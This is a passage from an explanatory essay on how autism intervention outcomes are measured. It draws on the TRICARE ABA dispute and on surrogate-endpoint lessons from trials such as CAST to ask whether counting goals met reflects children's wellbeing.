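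Suppose Ines has three goals and scores +1 for the break card, 0 for asking for help with her shoes and +1 for playing beside another child. The sum is 2, the square root is about 2.19, and her overall score is about 59. If the analyst had been more cautious at the start and set each expected result one step lower, the same behaviour would earn +2, +1 and +2. Her overall score would be about 73, and the programme would look far more successful.

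A buyer can check for this by looking at the average score over many children, which should be close to 50 if the team predicts well. A clinic that averages 65 year after year may be exceeding its staff's expectations every time, but more likely the staff have learned to expect little. It helps if somebody outside the team reviews the five descriptions before treatment and a different person scores the result. Even so, the method is better suited to individual goals than to comparing clinics, because +1 means something different for every child.

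### Testing the skill somewhere else

Researchers sort measures in two ways. A proximal measure tests what staff taught, while a distal measure tests something broader that the teaching might improve. A context-bound measure tests the person in much the same situation as the teaching, while a generalised measure tests them with different people or materials, or in a different place. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations.

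| | Context-bound | Generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal | Ines hands the break card to her technician in the therapy room | She hands it to a nursery assistant who has never taught her |
| Distal | The technician counts everything Ines communicates during a session | A speech therapist she has never met assesses her communication during play |

In 2013, Paul Yoder and colleagues examined how much this matters in research on social communication in autistic children. McDaniel, Brady and Warren (2021) report the results in *Effectiveness of Responsivity Intervention Strategies on Prelinguistic and Language Outcomes* as the probability that a measure showed a statistically significant effect.

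| Type of measure | Probability of a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Proximal | 63% |
| Distal | 39% |
| Context-bound | 82% |
| Generalised | 33% |

Changing the situation made a bigger difference than changing the skill. A clinic that tests only in its own therapy room will therefore usually report improvement. The percentages don't show how large the effects were, and a small study can miss a real effect on a distal measure because many other things influence that measure. But a later meta-analysis, which McDaniel and colleagues also cite, found that the size of the effect on social communication depended on the context too.

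If Ines does poorly outside the therapy room, she may have learned to use the card but not started using it at nursery, or she may never have learned to use it properly. Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond intervention into daily life*, point out that researchers need two proximal measures to distinguish these cases, one in the original setting and one elsewhere. If Ines uses the card properly in the therapy room, the analyst could have several adults practise with her in several rooms. Otherwise, the teaching itself needs to change. If a child shows a skill at nursery that she never showed in the clinic, she probably learned it some other way, and it shouldn't be credited to the programme.

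Carruthers and colleagues looked for randomised trials with both measures among children under six. They found nine in which the children had learned the skill, and in eight of these the children used at least some of it in another context. This is encouraging, since people often say that autistic children can't generalise. But the sample is small, and it is favourable because the reviewers left out three trials in which the children hadn't learned the skill. Even in the successful trials, only some skills carried over.

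Older children can learn social skills without using them much more. Gates, Kang and Lerner (2017), in *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder*, combined 19 randomised trials of social skills groups. They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between the treated and untreated groups in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The young people's own reports showed a very large gain in knowledge of social skills (1.15), but only a small and uncertain gain in using them (0.28). Teachers reported no significant improvement. A quiz at the end of such a course would have overstated how much the young people's social behaviour improved.

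The most recent evidence is a little more hopeful. *From Self-Regulation to Function* (So, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 randomised trials, with 1,655 participants in total, of programmes that teach autistic children and young people to manage their emotions, behaviour or attention. It also examined everyday functioning, such as communication and taking part in school. The effect was 0.76 on functional outcomes close to what the programmes taught. On more distant ones it was about a third as large, at 0.25, which is small but probably real.

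The researchers had not planned this comparison when they registered the review, so it is exploratory. The gap was less certain in trials that compared the programme with another active treatment. Overall, the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find no functional benefit. Programmes that deliberately supported generalisation did not do significantly better than the others, but the small number of trials makes this a weak test. The review by So and colleagues did not count measures of general wellbeing as functional outcomes, so even its distant outcomes stop at the third link in the chain from a recorded response to a good life.

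### Who does the scoring

The person who scores the child can also influence the result. Suppose Ines's mother has driven her to the clinic four times a week for a year. When she fills in a questionnaire about Ines's communication, she may in good faith report more progress than a stranger would, because she has been hoping for it and the clinic has taught her what to look for. In a trial, only parents in the treatment group would tend to do this, so their children would seem to have gained more than they did.

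McDaniel and colleagues call this correlated measurement error. It can arise when the scorer knows which children received the treatment, or when the person who delivered the treatment also administers the test. Researchers can reduce it through blinding, which here means giving video recordings to scorers who don't know which group each child was in. Blinding is hard in an ordinary clinic, but a clinic could at least ask someone from another team to score a few recordings in random order, without saying which came first.

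Project AIM, a meta-analysis of treatments for young autistic children, shows how much the evidence depends on these precautions. The 2023 update, *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)*, included 252 studies with 13,304 participants. As Sandbank and colleagues applied increasingly strict conditions, fewer benefits remained statistically significant.

| Evidence included | Significant effects that remained |
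|---|---|
| Randomised trials only | Several, including behavioural programmes on emotional or challenging behaviour (0.58) and naturalistic programmes on language (0.16), adaptive behaviour (0.23) and social communication (0.35) |
| Also without reports from parents or teachers | Developmental programmes on social communication (0.31), and naturalistic programmes on social communication (0.36) and on autistic characteristics (0.44) |
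| Also without outcomes at high risk of bias from unblinded scoring | Naturalistic programmes on autistic characteristics (0.30) |

In the first version of Project AIM, published in 2020, no effect remained once the researchers required both randomisation and blinded scoring. The treatments may still work, because each condition removes data, and with less data a real effect can easily fall short of significance. But anyone who quotes a large benefit is probably relying on studies with weaker safeguards. The one effect to survive every condition is a reduction in autistic characteristics, which tends to be a low priority for parents and autistic adults.

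Removing parents' reports also has a disadvantage. Ines's mother sees her at breakfast, in the supermarket and at bedtime, while a blinded scorer may see ten minutes of play with a stranger. The scorer is less biased but could easily miss a change that matters at home. An analyst who wants to know about daily life should keep the mother's report and look for a second source to confirm it, such as the nursery's notes on how often Ines asked for a break.

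Some tests may be bad at detecting change. Pereira, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Properties of the Standardised Instruments*, reviewed 49 studies of programmes that dealt at least partly with the social use of language in autistic children. All 19 standardised tests used in the studies had some evidence of reliability (giving consistent results) and validity (measuring what they should). None had reported evidence of responsiveness, the ability to detect a change when one has happened. A test can be good at distinguishing one child from another even if its scores hardly change when a child learns something useful. Pereira and colleagues note that Project AIM's analysis of language outcomes did not consider the quality of the tests, so nobody knows how far weak tests affected its results.

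### The dispute over the US military's autism programme

Most of the errors so far have made treatment look better than it is, but the US military's autism programme illustrates the risk of making it look worse. TRICARE, the health plan for military families, has paid for ABA since 2014 through a temporary scheme, the Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration. In the 2019 fiscal year, the scheme cost $370.4 million and served about 16,000 people.

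The scheme required clinics to submit scores on three standardised tests. The Pervasive Developmental Disorder Behavior Inventory (PDDBI), a questionnaire for parents or teachers, caused the trouble. Its autism composite combines six areas of behaviour into one score, with lower scores meaning milder difficulties. TRICARE West's *Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration*, a guide for clinics, states that the scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It also instructs clinics to let the PDDBI "guide every aspect of treatment".

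In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Defense (2020) analysed parents' scores for 3,794 children who had received ABA for at least 18 months. On average, the composite improved by 2.5 points in the western region and 2.4 in the eastern. Both changes were statistically significant, but the Department called them extremely small. Children who received more hours of ABA did not improve more, and in the eastern region they did slightly worse. The Department concluded that ABA, as the scheme delivered it, was "not working for most TRICARE beneficiaries".

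The scores don't justify that conclusion. The Department had no comparison group, and it admitted that it couldn't tell whether ABA, other services or growing older had caused the changes. Yet it treated the lack of a link between hours and improvement as a strong sign that ABA was having little effect. But clinicians tend to prescribe more hours for children with greater difficulties. If those children would otherwise have made slower progress, the extra hours could have helped them a good deal without any such link appearing in the scores.

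The main critic was Ira Cohen, the psychologist who created the PDDBI. Military Times' *DoD's conclusions flawed about military children's progress with autism therapy, expert says* (2021) reports that Cohen reviewed six of the Department's reports for the National Coalition for Access to Autism Services, which campaigns for coverage of ABA. Cohen had an interest in defending the test and the coalition in defending the therapy, but most of the objections concern how to score and interpret the test, so others can check them against its manual.

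In *Key Points from the Technical Report*, a presentation to the National Academies, Cohen (2024) first objects to a 2018 report in which the Department had PDDBI or other results for about 14,000 children but analysed only 651. The Department explained that many scores were 0, which it took to mean that someone had left a section incomplete. According to Cohen, a 0 means that the child doesn't show the behaviour. Under the manual, examiners should also enter 0 if a parent skips the speech questions because the child can't say words.

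This mistake could remove children who had improved. A boy might score 0 at the second assessment because he no longer flapped his hands, and a girl might have scored 0 at the first because she could not yet talk. The Department would have dropped both. Zeros may not explain the whole loss, because the 14,000 included children with only one completed assessment, whose change could not be measured. Cohen says the Department never corrected the problem in later reports, despite a meeting about it at the Pentagon in February 2020.

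Cohen also objects that the 2018 report sometimes compared a parent's first score with a teacher's second one. The Department believed that parents and teachers gave very similar scores, but the manual reports a correlation of only 0.32 between them. This was a serious flaw in the 2018 report, but it matters less for the 2020 report, which used only the parent form.

The most useful objection for anyone who designs a measure is that the Department ignored what each child was learning. Cohen invents an example in which children's programmes target social and language skills. Their scores rise by 8 points for approaching other people and by 5 for expressive language, but the composite rises by only 3 because it includes areas nobody worked on, which changed little or got slightly worse. The average for a large group hides even more if each child has different goals.

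Cohen and the Department also disagree about what counts as a small change. Cohen says the Department expected an improvement of one standard deviation, or 10 points, within a year. According to the manual, children with a more severe form of autism differ from those with a milder form by only 5 points on average. An improvement of 2.5 points is half that gap, so it may not be trivial. But parents and children might not notice a change of that size, and Cohen agrees that the data can't establish what caused the improvement.

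A year after the critical report, the Department's account had changed. *DoD Keeping Its Autism Care Program Through 2028*, an article from the Military Officers Association of America, says the 2021 report found statistically significant improvement in 57% of participants and no improvement or worsening in 43%.

In 2025 the National Academies largely agreed with the critics. They found that the scheme had no proper evaluation plan and no justification for its choice of tests. They advised the Defense Health Agency, which runs TRICARE, to stop requiring the tests, end the temporary scheme and cover ABA as a basic benefit. They also concluded that ABA meets the Department's standard of reliable evidence, which gives the most weight to well-controlled studies of clinically meaningful outcomes.

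For comprehensive programmes, this verdict rests on at least 37 controlled trials, of which only four were randomised, so it is less secure than it sounds. The trials still help explain the military scores. They found positive effects on autistic characteristics, but unlike the gains in IQ and adaptive behaviour, these were too small to be clinically significant. The Department had judged the programme by a composite of autistic characteristics, the outcome least likely to show a benefit. Its 2020 report contained no results for adaptive behaviour, because no child yet had two years of scores on the Vineland, the scheme's measure of everyday skills.

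The scheme's rules made it even harder to match teaching to testing. The National Academies report that the scheme paid only for goals related to the core symptoms of autism and prohibited clinics from working on activities of daily living, such as washing and dressing, which the Vineland covers. A clinic that followed the rules could therefore be marked down for skills it was not allowed to teach.

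The Department, now named the Department of War, has not accepted the verdict. Its *Annual Report on Autism Care Demonstration Program* (2026) repeats that ABA falls short of the Department's evidence standard. Becker's *Senators urge Defense Department to expand autism therapy coverage under Tricare* reports that two senators urged the Department in June to act on the National Academies' recommendations.

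The same annual report also contains more favourable scores than those of 2020, with average results improving by 3.5 points on the PDDBI, 3.1 on the Vineland and 1.0 on the Social Responsiveness Scale. The analysts also replaced the total number of hours with the share of authorised hours that each child received. Children who received a larger share improved significantly more on the Vineland and the Social Responsiveness Scale. This comparison is fairer because it accounts for how much treatment each child's clinician thought necessary. But families who manage to attend most sessions may differ from other families in ways that also help their children.

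Neither the earlier scores nor these better ones establish whether ABA worked. There is still no comparison group, parents completed most of the questionnaires, and the Department of War acknowledges that its statistical models explain at most 20% of the variation in progress. To find out whether the therapy helps, the Department would have to record what each child's programme was meant to teach, test those skills outside the sessions, and compare the results with those of similar children who had not yet started.

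## Testing whether a measure can stand in for the outcome that matters

Suppose Ines's clinic records everything well. Its mastery criteria are hard to pass by luck, a second observer agrees with the technician, and the nursery confirms that Ines uses the break card there. The clinic then buys software, and its children start to meet 20% more goals. The managers still wouldn't know whether the children were better off, and they couldn't find out by recording more carefully.

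Medical researchers have the same difficulty with surrogate endpoints, which are measures used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as tumour size in place of survival. Surrogates usually make trials quicker and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Researchers learned much of what they know about when to trust a surrogate after a disaster with heart drugs in the 1980s.

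### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, which are extra heartbeats that come too early. Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that survivors with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the beats. They reasoned that the drugs should therefore reduce the risk of sudden death, as cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in the NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions based on this reasoning.

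A few sceptics wanted a trial that counted deaths. Many doctors thought this would be unethical, because they believed the drugs obviously worked and half of the patients would go without them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) first ran a pilot study with about 500 patients. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, reports that the pilot showed a larger trial was feasible but was too small to detect an effect on mortality. The full trial began in June 1987.

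The investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first took one or more of three drugs openly, to see whether any of them suppressed the beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage. A drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). This selection favoured the surrogate, because the comparison included only patients whose beats a drug could suppress. Failure to suppress the beats in the first stage therefore could not explain the result.

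In April 1989 the trial's independent safety board reviewed the data, and the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) summarises the final count, which covers 1,498 patients followed for ten months on average.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
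|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. That is 2.4 times the risk, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which doctors had expected the drugs to prevent. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the drug companies' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs when the results became public.

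Watching for side effects would not have helped much, because fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups. The investigators never established how the drugs killed people. The third drug, moricizine, showed no significant excess of deaths in 1989, and the investigators kept testing it. They had to stop in August 1991 because it too had produced excess deaths.

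Doctors could not have discovered the danger by comparing their own patients either. In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) followed 318 patients who came through the open stage but did not enter the randomised comparison, mostly because no drug suppressed their beats or because they had adverse events. Of these, 8.5% died or needed resuscitation from a cardiac arrest, compared with 4% of the patients on placebo. The placebo patients, who weren't taking a drug, did better because their hearts were healthier to begin with, and the difference was no longer significant once Wyse and colleagues compared similar patients. A doctor who saw only the original difference could easily have concluded that people live longer when a drug suppresses their beats.

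A clinic might find that children who meet many goals are happier than children who meet few. But the first group may have had fewer difficulties at the start, so the comparison doesn't show how a child's happiness would change if the clinic got her to meet more goals.

### Later failures and a surrogate that holds up

The biostatistician Thomas Fleming described several later failures in a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). One involved Epogen, a drug that raises the share of red cells in the blood of people with kidney failure. Researchers compared a standard dose with a higher one. Within each group, patients whose red-cell level was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised the level by nearly 10 points, so it should have cut deaths by about a quarter, but the death rate was 30%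 higher than on the standard dose. Fleming attributes this to other effects of the drug, probably including blood clots.

The correlation was strong within both groups of the trial but still led to the wrong prediction, so the trial is a better warning for clinics than the heart drug example. A clinic could find that wellbeing rises with the number of goals met in each of its programmes and still be wrong to switch to the programme with the most goals met.

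Torcetrapib was another failure, and it showed that a surrogate that works for one drug can fail for the next. Trials of statins had led researchers to expect that drugs that improved cholesterol levels would save lives. Adding torcetrapib to a statin improved those levels further, but more patients died than on the statin alone, and researchers had to end the trial early.

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, accept blood pressure as a surrogate in trials of drugs for high blood pressure. They base this on many completed trials, which let researchers compare each drug's effect on blood pressure with its effect on patients' health, rather than on the fact that people with high blood pressure have more strokes. DeMets and colleagues add that such a validation applies only to the class of drugs studied, and that extending it from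 adults to children calls for caution.

Cardiologists responded to these failures by running large trials that counted deaths and heart attacks. According to a historical review from the National Academies, within a few years they rarely used surrogates, while other fields of medicine lacked the money for such trials and kept arguing for surrogates. Autism services are closer to those other fields, since even the largest military scheme has never had a comparison group.

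### Prentice's criteria

Under the definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on a surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

Prentice then gives two conditions that researchers can check. He writes them for the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time, but they are easier to follow for a single measurement. Let Z be the programme a child receives, G the number of goals she meets and W her wellbeing afterwards. The conditions are:

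- P(W | G, Z) = P(W | G). Once we know how many goals a child met, knowing which programme she was in tells us nothing more about her wellbeing.
- P(W | G) ≠ P(W). Knowing how many goals she met does tell us something about her wellbeing.

The requirement that the programme add no information is much harder to meet. Suppose one programme drills children at a table and another teaches during play. If, among children who met exactly 12 goals, those from the play programme are happier, then goal attainment doesn't capture something that matters, perhaps that the drills were unpleasant. It therefore isn't a valid surrogate for comparing these two programmes.

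The reason the condition works is visible in the formula for average wellbeing under a programme z:

E(W | z) = Σ E(W | g) × P(g | z), summed over every possible number of goals g.

If the condition holds, the programme appears only in the last term, the share of children who meet each number of goals. A programme could then change average wellbeing only by changing those shares, so two programmes with the same shares would produce the same average wellbeing.

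The reverse doesn't quite follow. A programme could lead some children to meet more goals and others fewer, with effects on wellbeing that exactly cancel. Prentice rules this out with a further assumption, which he considers usually harmless. His definition also concerns only whether there is a difference, so it doesn't guarantee that the programme with more goals met is the better one, which a buyer of software needs to know.

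Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing two drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, goal attainment might be a fair measure for comparing two ways of prompting Ines to use the same card, because the goal is worth the same to her either way. It is a much worse measure for comparing two ways of choosing goals, because the method affects how much the chosen goals are worth to her. A vendor who has shown that goal attainment works for evaluating prompting software therefore can't assume that it works for evaluating goal-selection software.

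He was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the standard, and checking them is difficult too. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the usual method, which is to predict the true outcome from the treatment and the surrogate together and see whether the treatment still makes a difference. A small study may have too little data to detect that difference. Even in a large study, passing the test doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points to common causes as one reason. For example, a family with plenty of time might practise Ines's targets with her at weekends and also make her happier in ways unrelated to them.

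### Four ways a surrogate fails

In 1996 Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a measure can track the outcome that matters and still mislead people about a treatment. Fleming gave medical examples of most of them in his 2011 talk. The examples about Ines below are invented. Where Fleming and DeMets write about a disease process, these examples refer to whatever is making Ines's life harder, which isn't the same thing as her autism.

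**The measure doesn't affect the outcome.** Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have a high count of certain immune cells. Raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy doesn't reduce the risk, because the low count doesn't cause the infection. Suppose children who often look at people's faces also tend to have more friends, because both depend on how comfortable they are with people. If Ines learns to look at faces on request, she meets the goal without becoming more comfortable with people, so she doesn't make more friends.

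**The measure covers only one of several causes of the outcome.** Researchers considered judging an antibiotic by whether it cleared a dangerous bacterium from the gut. Patients could still get a bloodstream infection from bacteria on their skin, so a clear gut might not mean they were safe. In the illustration, Ines's days at nursery depend on whether she can ask for a break, but also on how loud the room is and whether other children let her play. A programme that only teaches her to ask could meet all its goals while her days remained mostly miserable.

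**The treatment bypasses the measure.** Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells are bad at killing bacteria. Researchers nearly judged a drug, gamma-interferon, by its effect on bacterial killing, but ran a trial that counted infections instead. The drug reduced infections by 70% with no measurable effect on bacterial killing. In Ines's case, the nursery might put down carpets and let her arrive before the crowd. She would be much calmer but would not meet more goals than before, so a manager who looked only at the record would see no reason to keep the changes.

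**The treatment acts outside the process it is meant to change.** Fleming puts the heart drugs in this category because they suppressed the beats but killed patients through some other process. The equivalent for Ines would be a programme that teaches her to use the card but takes up so many hours that she misses her nap and has no time to play. She might also learn that adults ignore her when she pulls away. The target data would be excellent and would show none of these harms unless somebody had decided to record them. Side effects can also be good, for example if she grows fond of her technician.

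Goal data can therefore make a programme look better or worse than it is. A measure that is off the causal path usually makes it look better, and one that the treatment bypasses makes it look worse. Fleming also warns that unrecorded benefits and harms can cancel out, so the overall effect may match the effect predicted from the surrogate even though the treatment is harming people in a way that a better version could avoid.

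### How more goals can mean less wellbeing

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still make the outcome worse, even when a better score on the surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can happen even when the measure is good for everyone, as in this invented example with 100 children, where every goal helps every child who meets it.

A clinic replaces part of its teaching with exercises on a tablet. Eighty of the children each meet five more goals than before, but these are small ones, such as naming more colours, worth 0.1 points of wellbeing each. The other 20 can't manage the tablet, and they lose time with a technician who was teaching them to use a communication device. They each meet two fewer goals, worth 2 points each, because for these children a goal might be being able to say that something hurts.

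| | 80 children | 20 children | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in goals met, per child | +5 | −2 | +3.6 |
| Value of each goal | 0.1 | 2 | |
| Change in wellbeing, per child | +0.5 | −4 | −0.4 |

The average number of goals rises by (80 × 5 − 20 × 2) / 100 = 3.6, and average wellbeing changes by (80 × 0.5 − 20 × 4) / 100 = −0.4. In a report to a payer, the goal results would look like a clear success, since four in five children improved and the average rose substantially. With these values, average wellbeing falls even if as few as 12 of the 100 children are in the group that loses.

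The example assumes only that goals differ in value and that the children who lose goals lose the valuable ones, so the problem can arise without side effects or bad goals. This is a realistic worry because a goal that changes a child's life often takes much longer to teach than the name of a colour. If a clinic knew each goal's value to the child, it could avoid the mistake by weighting the goals accordingly. Even without those values, it can report how many children met fewer goals than before and which goals they lost, which would have been enough to warn the clinic here.

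### Choosing a policy with a surrogate index

Besides comparing programmes, adaptive software has to follow a policy, which is a rule for choosing each person's next action based on what the software has recorded. The results that matter may arrive years later, after the software has made thousands of choices.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, tackle this problem for a newspaper, *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which subscribers to offer a discount. It cared about revenue over several years but couldn't wait that long to decide. The researchers used a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome:

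Ỹ = E(Y | S, X), estimated from historical records.

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early measures and X is what was known about the person beforehand. For the newspaper, S was what each subscriber paid and read in the first six months. For a child, S might include goals met, use of each skill at nursery and how often she refuses to take part, and Y might be her wellbeing two years later. The clinic would need past records of both the early measures and the later wellbeing of the same children.

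The method depends on three assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets which action, at least among people with the same characteristics, and everyone has some chance of getting each one. A randomised experiment ensures this.
- Once we know the early measures and the person's characteristics, the action tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. This is Prentice's demanding condition again, but it is easier to satisfy with several measures than with one, because a treatment can work along several paths.
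- The early measures predict the long-term outcome in the new group just as they did in the historical records. If a clinic has since started setting easier goals, the old records will overstate what a goal is worth.

In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the treated group paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues later compared the policy they learned from the index with one learned from actual long-term revenue, and found no statistically significant difference in performance. The index also did better than short-term proxies. They estimate that using the index earned the newspaper $4–5 million more than its previous practice over three years and two experiments.

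This is good evidence that the method can work, but a newspaper is an easy case. What subscribers pay in the first six months is closely related to what they pay later, and the newspaper had the payment history of earlier subscribers, whereas a clinic seldom knows how its former clients are doing. Yang and colleagues also kept some randomness in who received which offer so that they could update the policy. A clinic could randomise between two equally acceptable ways of prompting, but it would be wrong to randomly assign a child to a programme it had reason to think was worse for that child.

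They note that choosing a policy is somewhat less demanding than measuring an effect accurately. If a system only has to choose between two programmes for one child, the index can be quite wrong about the size of the difference, as long as it gets the sign right. This condition, called sign preservation, means that whenever the index favours a programme for a particular kind of child, that programme really is better for her.

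The example of the 100 children shows how much this can help. The 80 gain both goals and wellbeing from the tablet and the 20 lose both, so counting goals within each group correctly shows whether the tablet raises or lowers wellbeing. The error came from averaging over all 100 children.

| Policy | Average change in goals | Average change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the tablet | 0 | 0 |
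| Everyone uses the tablet | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| Only children who meet more goals with it use the tablet | +4.0 | +0.4 |

A system that decides child by child would do well here, even though it has no information about what any goal is worth. One way it can fail is by counting a harm as a gain for some children. For example, it might count eye contact on request as a gain for a child who finds it distressing. It would then choose the wrong programme for every such child, and it would do more harm the better it was at teaching eye contact.

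The other, more common problem is sharing staff between children. Suppose a technician has a free hour each week, which would produce five more colour names for one child or two more messages on a communication device for another. Both effects are positive, so the signs are right, but a system that counts goals will choose the colours, for a wellbeing gain of 0.5 instead of 4. Sign preservation is enough when each child's programme can be chosen separately, but when children compete for the same hours, the system also needs a rough estimate of how much each goal adds to wellbeing.

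### What trials should report

CONSORT is a 25-item checklist that many medical researchers follow when they report a randomised trial. Manyara and colleagues extended it with CONSORT-Surrogate, for trials whose main outcome is or includes a surrogate. The extension modifies nine items and adds two, so that readers can learn that the endpoint is a surrogate, why the researchers chose it and what its limitations are. A companion checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, covers the plans researchers write before a trial starts.

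One item covers telling participants that the trial uses a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues searched for a published report that did this well but found none, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol. They also encourage researchers to measure the outcome that matters as a secondary outcome, to look for harm and to help others check the surrogate later.

These rules cover only reporting. They don't require researchers to change a trial's design, and they don't set out how to validate a surrogate. Following them would still improve most claims about goal-setting software. A vendor that ran a trial with goal attainment as its main outcome would have to present it as a substitute for wellbeing and defend the choice. Before signing up, parents would learn that the trial would count the goals their children met but would not establish whether the children were better off.

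### What a validation study of goal attainment would need

A validation study would need a specific comparison, such as goals that software selects against goals that an analyst selects. Researchers would randomly assign children to one of the two groups, or assign whole clinics if the children share staff. They would use the same method in both groups to record goals met, and would measure each child's wellbeing separately, ideally through people who don't know which group the child is in. They would also need to record the purpose of each goal, which children got worse, and how much of the child's time the programme took and how much distress it caused.

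One such trial can show that goal attainment is a bad surrogate, as the heart trial did for premature beats, but it can't establish a good one because it gives only one effect on goals and one effect on wellbeing. Researchers need many trials to see whether larger effects on goals go with larger effects on wellbeing. They could then fit a line through the paired results and estimate how many extra goals a programme must help people attain before a gain in wellbeing becomes likely.

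*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains why comparing individual patients is not enough to validate a surrogate. Candidate surrogates usually predict how individual patients will do, but a treatment's effect on the surrogate less often predicts its effect on the outcome. For example, among patients given immune drugs for cancer, those whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't. But across 24 trials that DeMets and colleagues discuss, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57, so the effect on shrinkage accounts for about a third of the variation in the effect on survival.

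Testing whether goal attainment can stand in for wellbeing would require a large number of children. A trial needs almost 400 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in wellbeing, of 0.2 standard deviations. Fleming describes how researchers used 18 trials to validate the return of colon cancer after surgery as a surrogate for survival. Eighteen trials of goal attainment, each with 400 children per group, would need over 14,000 children, more than took part in all the studies of early autism treatment in Project AIM. The results would also apply only to the kind of programme tested, so a major change in the software could make them obsolete.

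Fleming says of the colon cancer example that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". The cancer's return is so close to death that measuring it instead saves researchers only a little time. The same probably applies to goals. How often Ines asks for a break at nursery and gets one is likely to be a better surrogate than her scores in the therapy room, but anyone who goes to the nursery to count this could also look at how she is doing. Most clinics would do better to measure wellbeing directly in a sample of children than to try to prove that goal attainment can replace it.

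### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

The patients in the heart trial had few or no symptoms from their premature beats, so they had little reason to care about them except as a sign of danger. Once the drugs turned out to raise the risk of death, suppressing the beats was worth almost nothing. Goals in developmental intervention, however, often matter in themselves. Being able to ask for a break, use the toilet or tell someone that she is in pain is part of Ines's life going well, and it would be odd to demand a trial with thousands of children before teaching her to do these things.

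This is a good reason not to treat all goals as surrogates. For a goal with value of its own, the analyst mainly has to check that Ines can use the skill in daily life, that other people respond to it, and that the skill is worth the burden the teaching puts on her. But it doesn't justify using total goal attainment as a stand-in for her wellbeing, because the total counts these goals together with many that have little value in themselves. Matching coloured blocks, for example, may be worth teaching because it leads to something else, in which case somebody should check that it does.

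Death is also unusually easy to measure. Doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, and a count of deaths from all causes covers every way a drug could kill, including unforeseen ones. Wellbeing is much harder to measure. If a study found no link between goals met and wellbeing, it could be because goals don't matter much or because the wellbeing measure was poor. A strong link could appear because the same hopeful parent filled in both forms. Medicine has this problem too when the outcome is pain or fatigue. Fleming concedes that patients' own reports are hard to validate and often incomplete, but he does not conclude that researchers should fall back on whatever is easiest to count.

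Finally, goals vary in value, whereas a milligram of a drug is the same amount for every patient. One child's goal may be to name a colour and another's to say a first word. Even if trials showed that meeting five extra goals improves wellbeing on average, the finding would hold only as long as clinics kept setting goals of about the same value. A clinic can write easier goals, but a drug company can't make a patient's blood pressure easier to lower by redefining it.

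## Measuring wellbeing and its link to goals met

To find out whether meeting goals improves Ines's life, her clinic needs a measure of wellbeing that is separate from her goals. In the 2026 dialogue that Mathur and colleagues published, the two behaviour analysts said they could ask a single client what she wanted and record whether she got it. To compare clinics or analyse trials, they would need a standard measure of what a service does for autistic people on their own terms, and they knew of none. Chown and Suckle, the critics, didn't know of one either. They replied that there is very little research on autistic wellbeing, as opposed to wellbeing in general, and that researchers must fill this gap first. They also want autistic people who have been through ABA to help build the measure.

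Until somebody builds a dedicated measure of wellbeing, a clinic has to use tools designed for other purposes. It can ask the person, ask people who know her, or watch how she behaves.

### Asking the person

Autistic people seem to want researchers to measure quality of life. *The role of alexithymia and autistic traits in predicting quality of life* describes an online survey of 136 people, some of them self-diagnosed. They chose quality of life as the most important outcome more often than mental health, sleep or relationships.

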